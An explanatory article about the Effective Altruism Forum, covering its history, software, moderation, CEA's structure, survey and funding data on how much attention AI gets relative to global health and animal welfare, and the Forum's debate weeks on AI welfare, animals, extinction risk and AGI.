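# The Effective Altruism Forum and the debate over how much priority AI should get

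## What the EA Forum is and how it works

The Effective Altruism Forum, which regulars call the EA Forum or the Forum, is a public site for discussing how to do the most good with money and careers. It opened in September 2014. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), based in Oxford, owns and moderates it and pays the staff who run it. Anyone can read the site or open an account. Users often argue about which of the world's problems should get additional donations and graduates, and these arguments are increasingly about artificial intelligence.

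### Effective altruism and thinking on the margin

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then to do it. Its adherents look for evidence of what a donation or a career achieves, and are open to the possibility that those most worth helping live far away or are not human. Two of its oldest organisations come from Oxford. Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, asks people to pledge part of their income, usually 10%, to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, founded in 2011, gives career advice. According to CEA's *Our history*, the term "effective altruism" came out of the two organisations' search in 2011 for a name for a shared umbrella organisation.

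A cause area is a broad problem to work on, such as global health, animal welfare or AI safety (work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm). Most charities and donors start from a cause they already care about, but effective altruists try to compare causes to find where extra money or work would do the most good. They call this cause prioritisation.

"Extra" here means the next unit of money or work, given what others are already spending. Economists call this thinking on the margin. Suppose a malaria charity has spent £10 million and prevented 2,000 deaths, at £5,000 each, while a smaller vaccination charity has spent £1 million and prevented 125, at £8,000 each. The malaria charity has already covered the worst-affected districts, so its next £1 million would prevent only 100 deaths, while the vaccination charity could prevent another 125 with the same amount. A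 donor with £1 million should therefore give it to the vaccination charity, even though the malaria charity has the better record.

By the same reasoning, someone can think AI is the most important problem in the world and still send their next donation elsewhere, if AI work already has all the money it can use well. The invented example is also simpler than real life, since both charities prevent deaths. Different cause areas have no such common unit. A donor choosing between preventing deaths this year and slightly lowering the chance of a catastrophe in 2040 has to decide how much one is worth relative to the other, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that.

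### History

The Forum grew out of a group blog that ran from 2012 to 2014, according to its own wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*. It started with about 100 posts from the blog, and users added 43 more in the first month, according to *One month in, it's time for more introductions* (2014). The charity The Life You Can Save introduced Carey's *10 reasons to explore the new Effective Altruism Forum* (2014) to its supporters by promising articles "on topics ranging from cosmopolitanism to human extinction".

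*Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum* (2014) credits Mihai Badic with designing the first site and a company called Trike Apps with building it from the code of LessWrong, an older forum about rationality. The new site was a fork, meaning a copy of the code that is then developed separately. LessWrong was itself a fork of Reddit, according to the code repository *Effective Altruist Forum*. The Forum had no tie to any institution when it launched.

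CEA relaunched the site in November 2018 using a copy of LessWrong's code. The LessWrong team had written that code in 2017 to replace a Reddit fork it found too hard to maintain, according to *Forum Magnum*, LessWrong's description of the code. Replying to Habryka's *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched* (2018), the Forum's lead developer said CEA had made "fairly minimal changes" to the code. In 2021 the two teams merged their copies into a shared repository so that features built for one site could easily be used on the other.

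That arrangement is now ending. LessWrong moved to a different web framework in 2025 by making "some extremely large AI generated changes" to the existing code (Etherington, 2026, *EA Forum update*). The Forum's developers decided to write a new codebase because the old one was expensive to host and slow to repair, and CEA had less than one full-time engineer for the job. In June 2026 they switched over the home page, the post page and a few minor pages, which account for just over 80% of traffic. They expected the rest to take another 12 to 18 months. Users reported some bugs, including a broken tool for copying posts to LessWrong.

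### What a user sees and does

The front page is mostly a list of recent posts. A post can be a quick idea or a finished piece of research, but the ones that do well tend to be long. *Norms and features for the Forum* (2022) reports that the average post was 1,235 words long and that posts with 125 karma or more averaged 2,600.

Karma is the score that a post, comment or user gets from readers' upvotes minus their downvotes. "Strong" votes count for more, especially when they come from users with a lot of karma. The front page ranks posts by karma and recency, so a high score keeps a post visible for longer. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which doesn't affect the author's karma or the comment's ranking.

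Users can post rough or half-formed thoughts as quick takes, short notes that have their own section on the home page. Sarah Cheng, who ran the Forum from August 2024 until 2026, considers that section and another for popular comments among the site's better additions. She argues this in *Sarah Cheng's quick takes*, replying to a user who preferred the plainer design of 2018. Comments sit in threads under each post, and much of the serious disagreement happens there. The official guidance encourages people to change their minds in public. *You should write on the EA Forum* presents as a model an author who accepted a correction and rewrote even the post's title.

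CEA's staff and the moderators decide some of what readers see. A moderator checks every newcomer's first post before it can reach the front page. Later posts normally go there by default, although moderators can leave one in a "Personal blog" category that most readers never see. Posts about the EA community itself go into a separate Community section. *What's Changing With the New Forum?* (Gertler, 2018) describes an early form of that split, with "timeless" material on the front page. The team also curates posts it values by giving them a prominent place. In July 2026 Toby Tremlett, Cheng's successor, added a further selection with *The featured page*. One user objected that plenty of valuable posts get few upvotes, and that questions like their own would now be even less likely to be answered.

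Authors and readers label posts with topic tags, and anyone with an account can follow a topic or have its posts ranked lower in their own view. Someone who enters −40 for the AI safety tag will see AI safety posts ranked as if each had 40 less karma. Two regular users can therefore get quite different impressions of how much of the Forum is about AI.

Authors with 100 karma on LessWrong can crosspost, which publishes a post on LessWrong and the EA Forum at the same time. Later edits to the original also appear in the copy, but each version has its own comment thread, so the discussion may develop differently on each forum. The Forum team also emails a weekly digest of selected posts.

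### Who writes there

A small number of people do much of the writing on the Forum. Cheng (2025), in *What are we doing about the EA Forum?*, thought that the few very active users have "an outsized influence over the EA community as a whole", and that one thoughtful comment a week would be a significant contribution.

Organisations also use the Forum. Charities post updates, job advertisements and appeals for money. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that in 2025 a record 54 organisations joined Marginal Funding Week, when charities explain what they would do with additional donations. Researchers and funders post there too. The think tank Rethink Priorities shares the results of its regular survey of the movement, and EA Funds, which collects donations and makes grants from them, used the Forum to announce its merger with CEA. In 2025 Cheng wondered whether organisational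 news should move off the front page because it can discourage discussion.

In a popular comment under the same post, a user complained that the Forum is not much fun, with a tone like that of academic papers and users who tend to downvote jokes. Joanna Michalska replied that casual EA spaces already exist on Reddit, Slack and elsewhere. Michalska had seen several online groups gradually turn to casual chat until the people who had made them worth reading left, and thought the Forum's seriousness was worth protecting.

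### CEA and Effective Ventures

The Forum is a small part of what CEA does. CEA also runs the EA Global conferences, supports local and university groups, and has managed EA Funds since July 2025. It had 66 core staff at the end of 2025 and spent $21.8 million on operations that year, not counting grants. Since August 2024 it has publicly recommitted to a "principles-first" policy, which means that it promotes EA's way of reasoning and leaves open which cause area should get top priority.

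CEA's legal position is confusing because its name has referred to two different things. In 2011 CEA was only an umbrella over Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, registered the umbrella as a charity in November 2012. Over the following years CEA built its own programmes, including the relaunched Forum. In 2022 the umbrella charity renamed itself Effective Ventures, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" became the name of one project within it.

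Effective Ventures was a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that lends its charitable status and back office to projects that are not separate legal entities. The Forum's wiki entry *Effective Ventures* lists 80,000 Hours, the Forethought Foundation and EA Funds alongside CEA. This was the structure in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

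CEA has been slow to leave Effective Ventures. In January 2024, in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, CEA said that it would become independent and expected the process to take 12 to 24 months. By April 2025 Effective Ventures was winding down, and *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gave 1 July 2025 as the target date for leaving. CEA merged with EA Funds on that date but did not leave Effective Ventures. In early 2026 it was the last project still there and aimed to leave by the middle of the year.

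### How it differs from LessWrong

The Forum is separate from LessWrong, though a newcomer could mistake it for a branch of that site because the two share software and some members. In 2014, a commenter in an early *Open thread* pointed out that LessWrong belongs to an online rationalist culture distinct from effective altruism. The Forum is about doing good, while LessWrong is about thinking clearly on any subject that interests its members, including a great deal of technical work on AI. For example, a proposal for a safer way to train a language model would fit naturally on LessWrong, and a discussion of whether to fund that research instead of malaria nets would fit on the Forum. The boundary is loose in practice, and crossposting makes it looser.

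In the 2014 launch announcement, the founders predicted that few users of the new site would want to discuss the technical side of AI, and that those who did would do so on LessWrong. One commenter hoped for a balance of topics and did not want 10% of conversations to be about the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and only 1% about policy. Another replied, apparently joking, that balance surely meant 99% on that risk.

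### What the Forum is supposed to achieve

In 2018, CEA said it wanted the Forum to become "the central place where EAs make intellectual progress online". The opening post, which Habryka quoted at length, compared the movement to an academic field, which needs somewhere to publish, ways to get feedback and a body of shared knowledge so that people don't keep rediscovering the same ideas. The post suggested that amateurs could help, for example by collecting data on the number of invertebrates in the world or adjusting the model that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to estimate cost-effectiveness.

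In 2025, Cheng made a more guarded case for the Forum. Cheng argued that EA needs a central online space mainly because it creates common knowledge. People read the same arguments and know that others have read them, which conferences and local groups cannot easily reproduce. Cheng saw the Forum as the closest thing to such a space and thought improving it would be easier than building another. But Cheng admitted that if the Forum, the EA subreddit and EA Twitter all started from zero today, the Forum would not be the obvious place to gather.

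In support, Cheng cited the 2022 EA Survey, in which 36% of highly engaged respondents named "the online EA community" as important to their getting involved. That answer covered Facebook groups, Twitter and everything else online. Respondents could choose any number of factors and typically chose three. Sleegers and Moss report in *EA Survey 2022* that 58% of all respondents chose 80,000 Hours and 44% chose personal contact with other effective altruists. The survey first offered the Forum as a separate answer in 2024, when 23.3% of highly engaged respondents chose it, compared with 11.4% of the less engaged. All these figures are about how people joined the movement and don't measure whether reading the Forum changed what anyone thought most important.

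The evidence for that is mainly testimony. Cheng reproduced anonymised answers from a survey of Forum users. One respondent said they would have given to GiveWell by default in 2023 without the Forum's discussions of where to donate. Another said the site had updated their views on cause prioritisation. The Forum's own team selected these quotations to illustrate its value, so they show that such cases exist but give little indication of how common they are.

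In explaining the Forum's purpose in July 2026, Tremlett pointed to this kind of influence, saying that one of the most valuable things the site does is host "important conversations that could meaningfully shift the focus of funding and talent". Cheng, who had left CEA shortly before, divided effective altruism into two halves in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026): figuring out how to do the most good and putting the answer into practice. CEA had spent 2025 on growth, which serves the second half, but Cheng was not convinced that the first half was healthy.

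## How much of the Forum is about AI, and the fall in global health discussion

Much of the discussion on the Forum is now about AI, which can surprise people who find it through a general introduction to effective altruism. One newcomer, a former cosmologist who works on cultural loss, arrived after a workshop and counted at least six threads about AI among the eleven on the front page. The newcomer understood EA to have at least ten areas of interest, and had expected its leaders to see AI as a fad and use the attention it attracts to steer people towards more pressing problems.

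One user replied that most of the movement's leaders have long thought AI is the most important cause area. The same user wrote that AI is more fun to argue about online than poverty or animal welfare, but that plenty of EA money still goes to global health and nobody has to read the AI posts. Another user worried that people who had heard about several causes at a workshop might suspect a bait and switch when they saw a "wall of AI".

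A third user cited a 2024 survey in which AI and global health were almost tied as respondents' top priority, at just under a third each. The newcomer found this reassuring, since it seemed fair, allowing for fashion, that a cause put first by a third of people would get half the posts. But the other user pointed out that this third included only those who put AI first, and that a large majority of respondents had some concern about it. A cause's share of posts also differs from the share of people who favour it, work on it or fund it, and AI does not come first on all four measures.

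### Counting AI posts

The most detailed count by topic is *EA EDA* (2024), a Forum user's exploratory data analysis of posts and comments from 2023. It counted how often each topic tag appeared. AI safety ranked first by number of posts, but third by both comments and total karma, behind "Community" and "Building effective altruism", two topics about the movement itself.

AI safety became the leading topic in March 2023, probably because of the release of GPT-4 and an open letter about AI from the Future of Life Institute. Global health and development also grew that year, from 9.9% of posts to 14.7%, and animal welfare grew from 7.9% to 13.9%, although the author thought the end-of-year giving season might explain some of these two increases. Only the two topics about the movement, which had dominated the site after the FTX collapse, shrank, so AI's rise in 2023 did not displace global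 health posts.

Tags are a rough measure. Most posts have several, so a post about how AI will affect farmed animals would count towards both topics. The average post had 1.6 tags in September 2014 and 3.9 in June 2023, which raises the apparent share of almost every topic. But the AI safety tag misses some posts about AI, since large language models have a separate tag.

A topic can attract comments because it is easy to talk about. *EA EDA* points out that it is hard to form an opinion on the effect size in a nutrition trial but very easy to produce a "scorching hot take about AI from first principles". High karma may just mean that many people saw a post and voted. Three of the five topics with the highest average karma in 2023 were kinds of criticism of effective altruism.

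The evidence for later years is weaker. Brooks and two colleagues on a fellowship about AI and human reasoning collected the Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, and Brooks produced a one-sentence summary of each month from January to August 2025. Six of the eight summaries mention AI, and only February's mentions global health, because of a funding crisis. Brooks also tracked keywords and found that "nematode" was more popular than "existential risk" in July. Brooks guessed that people concerned with animal suffering were becoming more vocal as the movement turned towards AI. The summaries indicate what people discussed, but a few prominent posts could easily skew a month's summary.

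AI safety has probably been the largest cause on the Forum since 2023, but none of these counts shows that it makes up half of all posts. The newcomer had counted only the threads on one day's front page.

### Laing's count of global health posts

Nick Laing, who lives in Uganda, joined the Forum in December 2022 and thought it the best place on the internet to discuss global health and development. In March 2026, he argued in *GHD discussion here is slowly dying* (Laing, 2026) that it was losing that role. About 1 post in 20 was still about global health, but these posts now averaged about 2 comments each, down from over 6. The Forum team had curated only two of them in the past year. Laing's post was popular, with 242 karma.

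Laing pulled the data from the site with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a day or two after following a tutorial on it. Laing doesn't explain what counted as a global health post, and the figure of 1 in 20 is much lower than the 10% to 15% that *EA EDA* found for 2023. Laing may have used a narrower definition, in which case the trend could still be right even if the levels aren't comparable.

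The starting date may also be a problem, because comments across the whole site peaked in November 2022, when FTX collapsed, and overall use has fallen since. Tremlett called the graph "definitely dismaying" and wondered what the trends looked like for other causes. Vasco Grilo, one of the Forum's most prolific commenters, tried to answer by going back to early 2021, when global health posts averaged about nine comments. He found that this average had since fallen by 78%. Over the same period, the time people spent on the site and the number of posts had both risen slightly, so time per post had hardly changed. Grilo inferred that comments per post had probably not fallen much across the whole site.

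That makes it more likely that global health has a problem of its own. The evidence is still indirect, because people can spend as long on a site as before but comment less. Nobody in the thread ran Laing's count for AI or animal welfare, which would have settled the question.

The number of curated posts is harder to interpret because it depends on the team's taste as well as on what people write. Laing thought that quality had dropped, though less than the figure of two suggests, and that the team might have overlooked a few decent posts.

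### Why the discussion might have shrunk

Laing offered seven guesses and was not sure of any of them. Two were about conversation moving elsewhere. Substack has grown, and so has the Slack workspace of Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities. Much of the serious thinking may also now happen inside organisations such as GiveWell and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the movement's largest funder.

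Several replies supported this. Michael Plant mentioned a workshop the day before where academics and staff from EA organisations had discussed how to compare measures of wellbeing with measures of health. Mo Putera suspected that these organisations had hired some of the best early commenters. Tony Senanayake thought many people had written on the Forum partly to get noticed by funders and employers, and that both now had more targeted channels. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, acknowledged that the organisation's internal Slack was perhaps "a very small part of the broader problem".

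Another guess was that the big questions in global health are largely solved. Laing didn't really believe this, but one commenter said that GiveWell's recent research had not been very surprising, and that many of the easier insights might already have been found. Someone planning an EA conference in Australasia also struggled to find global health talks that did more than describe another intervention. Laing replied with a list of open questions, including whether to support governments or bypass them, and how AI will transform the field. Laing also found that the number of posts had held steady while replies had fallen. If people had simply run out of things to say, one would expect posts to have fallen too.

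A commenter called Arepo suggested that global health is hard for amateurs to discuss because it relies heavily on evidence. Arepo had supported the cause for years but rarely felt able to add anything. Laing thought most of global health was "figure-out-able" and found some technical AI threads on LessWrong harder to follow. This is a fair objection, but much of the AI discussion on the Forum is less technical than LessWrong's.

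Laing also listed the movement's change of focus, which Arepo thought was the main cause. 80,000 Hours had moved almost entirely away from global health, and the EA Funds global health fund had stopped operating indefinitely. Arepo also believed that global health received only a small part of Coefficient Giving's budget. Michael Townsend corrected this, saying that Coefficient Giving had given $400 million of its total of more than $1 billion to global health and wellbeing in 2025. Tom Vargas of Rethink Priorities disputed Arepo's impression that the think tank had shifted towards animals, saying that its global health team still regularly produced reports, though many were not public.

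Arepo argued more convincingly that people have less reason to develop new global health ideas in public because so little money is available for them. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving do not accept unsolicited applications, which leaves few EA funders for someone with a new project to approach. Laing named two alternatives, a funding circle for new global health ventures and the blogger Scott Alexander's annual grants, but Arepo noted that the circle had finished one round the year before and was not advertising another.

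Laing's remaining guesses were about the Forum itself. Laing suggested that animal advocates were writing more and better posts, which might draw attention away from global health, and that the administrators, who had recently stopped a planned debate about democracy, could do more to encourage the subject. Laing also felt less at home on a front page that had become "a sea of AI and animal welfare". Months later, a long-time reader replied that the same impression was part of why they had never dared to comment.

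Nathan Young doubted that AI discussion was doing much better. Young thought the Forum wasn't a lively place for technical discussion of any kind, and that the enjoyable thing to discuss there was community drama.

### Whether the decline matters

Laing did not think it would be a disaster if global health discussion disappeared from the Forum, because priorities change, the site remains active, and perhaps it is more useful as a place for AI safety, animal welfare and community matters. But Laing knew of nowhere else online that discussed global health as well, and gave three other reasons for wanting the topic back on the Forum.

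One of Laing's concerns was fairness to the membership. Laing guessed that 10% to 20% of the community gives more time or money to global health than to any other cause, which was two to ten times global health's share of Forum content. If that share were 1 post in 20, the gap would still be large, at two to four times. Another concern was scrutiny, because a great deal of EA money goes to global health and fewer outsiders would be discussing where it goes. Laing also thought global health was one of the easiest ways into the movement. If newcomers found nothing on the Forum about helping people alive today, some would leave, and in the long run fewer people might work on AI safety and animals as well.

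The possible remedies were modest. Laing hoped that people at new global health charities would post more often and that existing users would make more effort to reply. Laing had also suggested that moderators highlight more global health posts, but toned this down after a commenter objected to favouritism. Tremlett asked for event ideas and said a week on global health was planned for April.

### What people favour, work on and fund

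If the Forum reflected the wider movement, its discussion would roughly follow what members think, what they do for a living or where the money goes. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan) summarises the 2024 EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities ran and about 1,850 people answered. A Giving What We Can memo by Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, covers money. None of the categories match exactly, but the differences between the Forum and the wider movement are large enough to be informative.

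| Measure | AI | Global health | Animal welfare | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the topic's tag, 2023 | Most of any topic | 10–15% | 8–14% | *EA EDA* |
| Preferred share of resources, 2024 | 35%, for all longtermist causes | 37%, for all near-term human causes | 24% | Ballan |
| People in EA work who work on it, 2024 | 42% | 19% | 18% | 2024 EA Survey |
| EA money, 2025 | 30%, for all global catastrophic risks | 50% | 10% | Moore |

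Respondents to the survey rated each cause on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". About 70% gave AI risks one of the top two ratings, as did about 70% for global health and poverty. AI risks got the top rating from 35% of respondents, compared with 30% for global health and 21% for animal welfare. In 2015 global health was the clear favourite. Ratings for AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first included them, and they are the only causes whose ratings have risen since 2022.

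In another question, people said how they would divide EA's resources between broad categories. On average, they gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to causes that help people in the near term, 24.3% to animals and 10.0% to other causes. These published averages add up to 105.9%. The longtermist category includes pandemics and other catastrophic risks as well as AI. "Longtermist" is also an awkward label for people who fear an AI catastrophe within ten years, although those who rated AI highly gave the category almost twice as much as others did.

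The best predictor of people's answers was how engaged they were with effective altruism. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. The Forum's regular writers are probably among the more engaged, which would explain some of its tilt towards AI. But the 29.6% that highly engaged respondents gave to near-term human causes is still several times those causes' apparent share of Forum discussion.

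The split of jobs between causes is closer to the Forum's balance of topics. About 630 of the survey's respondents worked for an EA organisation or did other direct EA work. Of these, 42% worked at least partly on AI risks and 19% on global health. People could name several causes, so these groups can overlap. The figures also leave out the many people in global health who have never thought of themselves as effective altruists.

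Funding follows a different pattern from Forum discussion. Moore estimates that EA donors and funders moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion the year before, with half going to global health. The share for global catastrophic risks rose from about 20% to 30%, which implies an increase from roughly $240 million to $600 million. The breakdown by cause is rough, and Moore made it with help from Claude.

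Two organisations account for most of the money. GiveWell moved about $490 million, all of it to global health. Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion, half of it to global catastrophic risks and about 35% to global health. This concentration may help explain why global health receives so much money but so little discussion on the Forum, since a handful of staff can direct hundreds of millions of dollars to malaria or vaccination without anyone needing to argue about it there. Ordinary members' donations may be split differently. The EA Survey last asked about them in 2020, when 62% of respondents said they gave to global health, 27% to animal welfare and 18% to AI and other long-term causes.

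Surveys also suggest that funding does not closely match the movement's stated preferences. Global health gets more than respondents wanted, and animals get less than half of what respondents wanted. Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, asked similar questions at a gathering of EA leaders, who also favoured giving animals roughly twice their current share or more. That survey had only 25 respondents.

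It is hard to say how much funding AI has taken from global health. *Historical EA funding data* (2022) put global health's share at about 63% of the $2.6 billion in recorded grants since 2012, but it covered fewer funders than Moore. Another user's update, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), initially concluded that EA grantmaking was in steady decline and that AI was displacing global health. Commenters then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to grant far more than the update had estimated. The author added the missing data and withdrew some of the conclusions. Within Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants, AI funding had grown while funding for the other risks had stayed about the same.

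One commenter raised a more basic problem with all such figures, which is that AI's share depends heavily on what counts as "EA funding". Evidence-based work on global health is older than effective altruism, and many funders of the same charities have no connection with the movement. Those funders might well provide most of the money.

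## Debate weeks: asking readers to weigh one cause against another

Forum users mostly discuss whatever interests them. During a debate week, the Forum team asks them to argue about the same question for seven days. Toby Tremlett ran the first in July 2024 and has run three more on a similar scale.

### How a debate week works

Tremlett puts one statement on a banner across the front page, above a line that runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Any logged-in user can place their avatar on the line, and everyone can see who stands where. In *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week (Oct 7-13)*, Tremlett (2024) announced two additions for the second week that users had asked for, a histogram of the votes and a box where voters can explain their position. The explanation pops up over the voter's avatar and appears as a comment in a linked thread, where people can reply.

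Voters can move their avatar during the week. In *Discussion Thread*, the thread for the third week, Tremlett (2025) noted that each explanation would appear with its author's first vote and, if they had since moved, their latest vote.

Tremlett also compiles a reading list and asks likely authors for posts. The last two debate weeks included a written symposium. In the one Tremlett organised, anyone could post a question, and a panel of participants who had signed up spent two hours online answering (Tremlett, 2026, *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*).

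Tremlett (2026), in *Propose a debate topic*, advised users to pick a statement that the average reader has no knee-jerk opinion about and that the Forum is likely to be split on. Ideally the person choosing has no strong view either, because leading wording is very hard to avoid.

The comment counts below come from the Forum's topic pages, such as EA Forum's *AI Welfare Debate Week (2024)*.

| Week | Topic | Voters | Final vote | Comments in main thread |
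|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 July 2024 | AI welfare | 558 | Well spread along the slider | 24 |
| 7–13 October 2024 | $100m for animals or global health | 564 | Average of 0.70, where 1 is full agreement that animals should get it | 380 |
| 17–23 March 2025 | Extinction risk or better futures | – | Published as a picture | 175 |
| 23–29 March 2026 | AGI and animals | – | Published as a picture; slightly more disagreement than agreement | 85 |

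### AI welfare, July 2024

The first statement was "AI welfare should be an EA priority". AI welfare, unlike AI safety, concerns the interests of AI systems themselves, if they have any. In its notes, the Forum team defined a priority as something that gets at least 5% of the movement's unrestricted money and talent.

The argument for voting yes was mostly about scale. Nobody knows whether an AI system could suffer, but if one could, people might run millions of copies of it. The user JWS objected, in *Making AI welfare an EA priority requires justifications*, that a potentially huge scale is not enough to make something a priority. One commenter disagreed with parts of that post and thought AI welfare was important, but agreed that the 5% bar was hard to defend. The commenter thought the field lacked the trained people and the clear strategy it would need to spend another $50 million a year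 well, and that trying to spend that much could easily make things worse.

Tremlett's goals for the week were 50 participants and the equivalent of 25 people moving by a quarter of the slider. *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* (Tremlett, 2024) reports 558 voters, of whom 53, almost one in ten, had moved at least that far. This is the best measurement of changed minds from any of the four weeks, but it doesn't show which way people moved or whether they later acted differently. It also misses anyone who read the posts and changed their mind before voting. Tremlett had hoped to find out which posts were most persuasive, but only 30 users named one, and Tremlett's own announcement ranked second.

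The week had less effect on the Forum as a whole. Users spent 127 hours on debate posts, 11.6% of all the time they spent on the Forum that week, but total daily use did not noticeably rise, so much of that time might otherwise have gone to other posts. Few new users joined. Seven of the 28 posts reached 50 karma, and six of those came from people Tremlett had personally approached, so the organiser had considerable influence over which arguments readers saw.

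The debate also had some small effects elsewhere. An EA organisation asked for the vote data to help with fundraising, and the forecasting site Metaculus ran its own "focus week". About half a dozen people came to a meetup on the subject, where the host described an AI that might be developing sentience. Almost everyone wanted to destroy it immediately, and they couldn't think of a way for an AI to show that it deserved moral concern without also showing that it was dangerous.

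Tremlett concluded that the next statement should be much more specific and the topic less niche.

### $100 million for animals or for global health, October 2024

The second statement was "It would be better to spend an extra $100m on animal welfare than ...". Tremlett chose a sum large enough for very ambitious projects. For comparison, the Against Malaria Foundation had raised $627 million since 2005, and US donors were giving an estimated $91 million a year to farmed animal advocacy.

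Aaron Bergman argued in the *Discussion thread* (2024) that the next dollar would almost certainly do more good if spent on animals. Bergman thought it might do five times or a thousand times as much good, but found it very hard to get the ratio below one. Vasco Grilo estimated that campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens were about 1,500 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

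Such figures depend on how much an animal's experiences count relative to a human's. Bergman used estimates from Rethink Priorities, and Jeff Kaufman replied in the same *Discussion thread* that a person could easily hold values that differ from them by many orders of magnitude. If chickens matter 10,000 times less than Rethink Priorities estimated, a thousandfold advantage becomes a tenfold disadvantage. Part of this disagreement is about values, so studying chickens cannot fully settle it.

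Another argument for global health was about the long run. In *Which arguments do you find compelling in debate week?* (2024), the user niplav expected factory farming to end this century but thought human civilisation might last much longer. Niplav argued that helping poor countries could reduce the risk of famine and war, and perhaps of nuclear proliferation, but saw no similar way for animal welfare to change humanity's course. The argument assumes that factory farming will end whatever advocates do, and that today's attitudes to animals won't affect how people treat them later.

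The vote strongly favoured animal welfare, with an average position of 0.70. Only 79 of the 564 voters put themselves in the quarter of the line most favourable to global health, including Kaufman, who was at the very end. Will MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, voted 0.32, on the global health side. Near-term human causes ranked above animals in the 2024 EA Survey, but the two results are compatible, since someone who wants global health to have the bigger budget might still give the next $100 million to animals.

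Tremlett later said the week had come "somewhat close" to too much agreement, and that a different statement might have produced better discussion and changed more minds. But agreement can be useful too. One user, on the EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* page, thought the vote was strong evidence that most people in EA considered animal welfare undervalued, which the usual posts and comments would never have captured. One donor, who regularly gave to the Against Malaria Foundation and GiveDirectly, said in a reply to *What would you do differently if you changed your mind* that they were leaning towards adding an animal charity, partly because so many Forum users favoured animals.

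### How an average can move when nobody changes their mind

That donor treated the vote as the wisdom of a crowd, so it matters who voted. *weeatquince's Quick takes* (2024) pointed out that animal charities feel much shorter of money than global health charities and probably get more of their funding from EA donors. Staff at animal charities therefore had more reason to take part and make their case.

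Suppose that on Monday, four global health workers vote 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means full support for animals, and two animal advocates vote 80. The average is 40. By Sunday, six more animal advocates have heard about the debate and voted 80. The average is now 60 and most votes favor animals, although none of Monday's voters has changed their vote. Conversely, if one person moves from 20 to 80 and another from 80 to 20, both have reversed their positions but the average stays the same.

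Another user accepted that there was probably some bias, but still thought most people on the Forum favoured animals. Global health is well established and instinctively appealing, so its supporters would presumably turn out too, and some did. EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* (2024) lists a post in which Nick Laing asked whether the Rethink Priorities estimates favour animals too much, which got 149 karma and 58 comments. Selection probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

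AI made the average vote harder to interpret. Tremlett allowed people to treat AI as the most important cause and judge the other two only by their effects on it. One user who did so leaned slightly towards global health because it might leave poorer countries' governments freer to reach international agreements, while animal welfare measures could raise food prices. A commenter called Jason would not want to follow votes based mainly on such indirect effects when deciding where to donate, and so suggested a button for marking them. Tremlett thought the reasons would be too varied for one button to capture.

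### Extinction or better futures, March 2025

The third week was for people who already care about the long-term future. *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025) gives the debate statement: "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the ..." than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". MacAskill took part in the symposium, which drew 154 comments.

Participants kept asking how anyone could make a surviving future better, according to a user on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page. This was perhaps the best reason to put extinction first, since an extinct civilisation can't improve anything and an effort with no practical plan is hard to fund. On the other side, MacAskill contributed a post about moral error as an existential risk, where the worry is that humanity might survive and still waste most of the future's potential value. EA Forum's *Existential Choices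 Debate Week* (2025) also lists a stranger argument from Maxime Riché, who estimated that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the cosmic resources humanity would otherwise have used, which would make human extinction a smaller loss to the universe than people usually assume.

The statement did not mention AI, but the choice it offered was unclear when applied to AI. One commenter in *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* thought almost all existential risk from AI concerns the value of futures where "we" survive, because intelligence that began on Earth would continue in the AI even if every human died. Another guessed that an AI takeover had about a one in three chance of killing nearly everyone within a century, and their vote depended on whether a takeover that left people alive counted as extinction. Two people could therefore agree that preventing an AI takeover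 was the best use of the next dollar and still put their avatars at opposite ends of the line.

A user called jackva objected to the whole week, arguing that an answer would rarely change what anyone did. Projects can reduce extinction risk or improve the futures where people survive, but jackva thought few do only one of these. Jackva also argued that discussing the trade-off in public could make the movement seem out of touch to more than 95% of people trying to do good.

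One reply was that EA owes some of its greatest contributions, including its early work on AI safety, to its willingness to discuss things that sounded weird. But jackva had no problem with individual users raising the topic, only with the Forum team drawing everyone's attention to it while the US government was dismantling its aid agency, USAID, and the post-war international order was in question. After ten years in the movement, jackva found this alienating and thought it supported the charge that effective altruists are armchair philosophers.

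Someone from EA Germany answered that organisations such as Founders Pledge were already responding to the aid crisis under their own names, which left the EA brand free to serve a small audience interested in first principles. But jackva disagreed, because those organisations have no forum of their own and outsiders will assume the EA Forum represents the movement. The stronger half of jackva's case is the point about practical use, given how differently voters understood the choice. There is little evidence that the week did any damage outside the movement.

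### AGI and animals, March 2026

The fourth statement, on a topic users chose by vote, was "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, particularly liked Aidan Kankyoku's framing of the practical question as whether to do AI work specifically for animals or rely on ordinary alignment work (getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values) to produce good outcomes for them.

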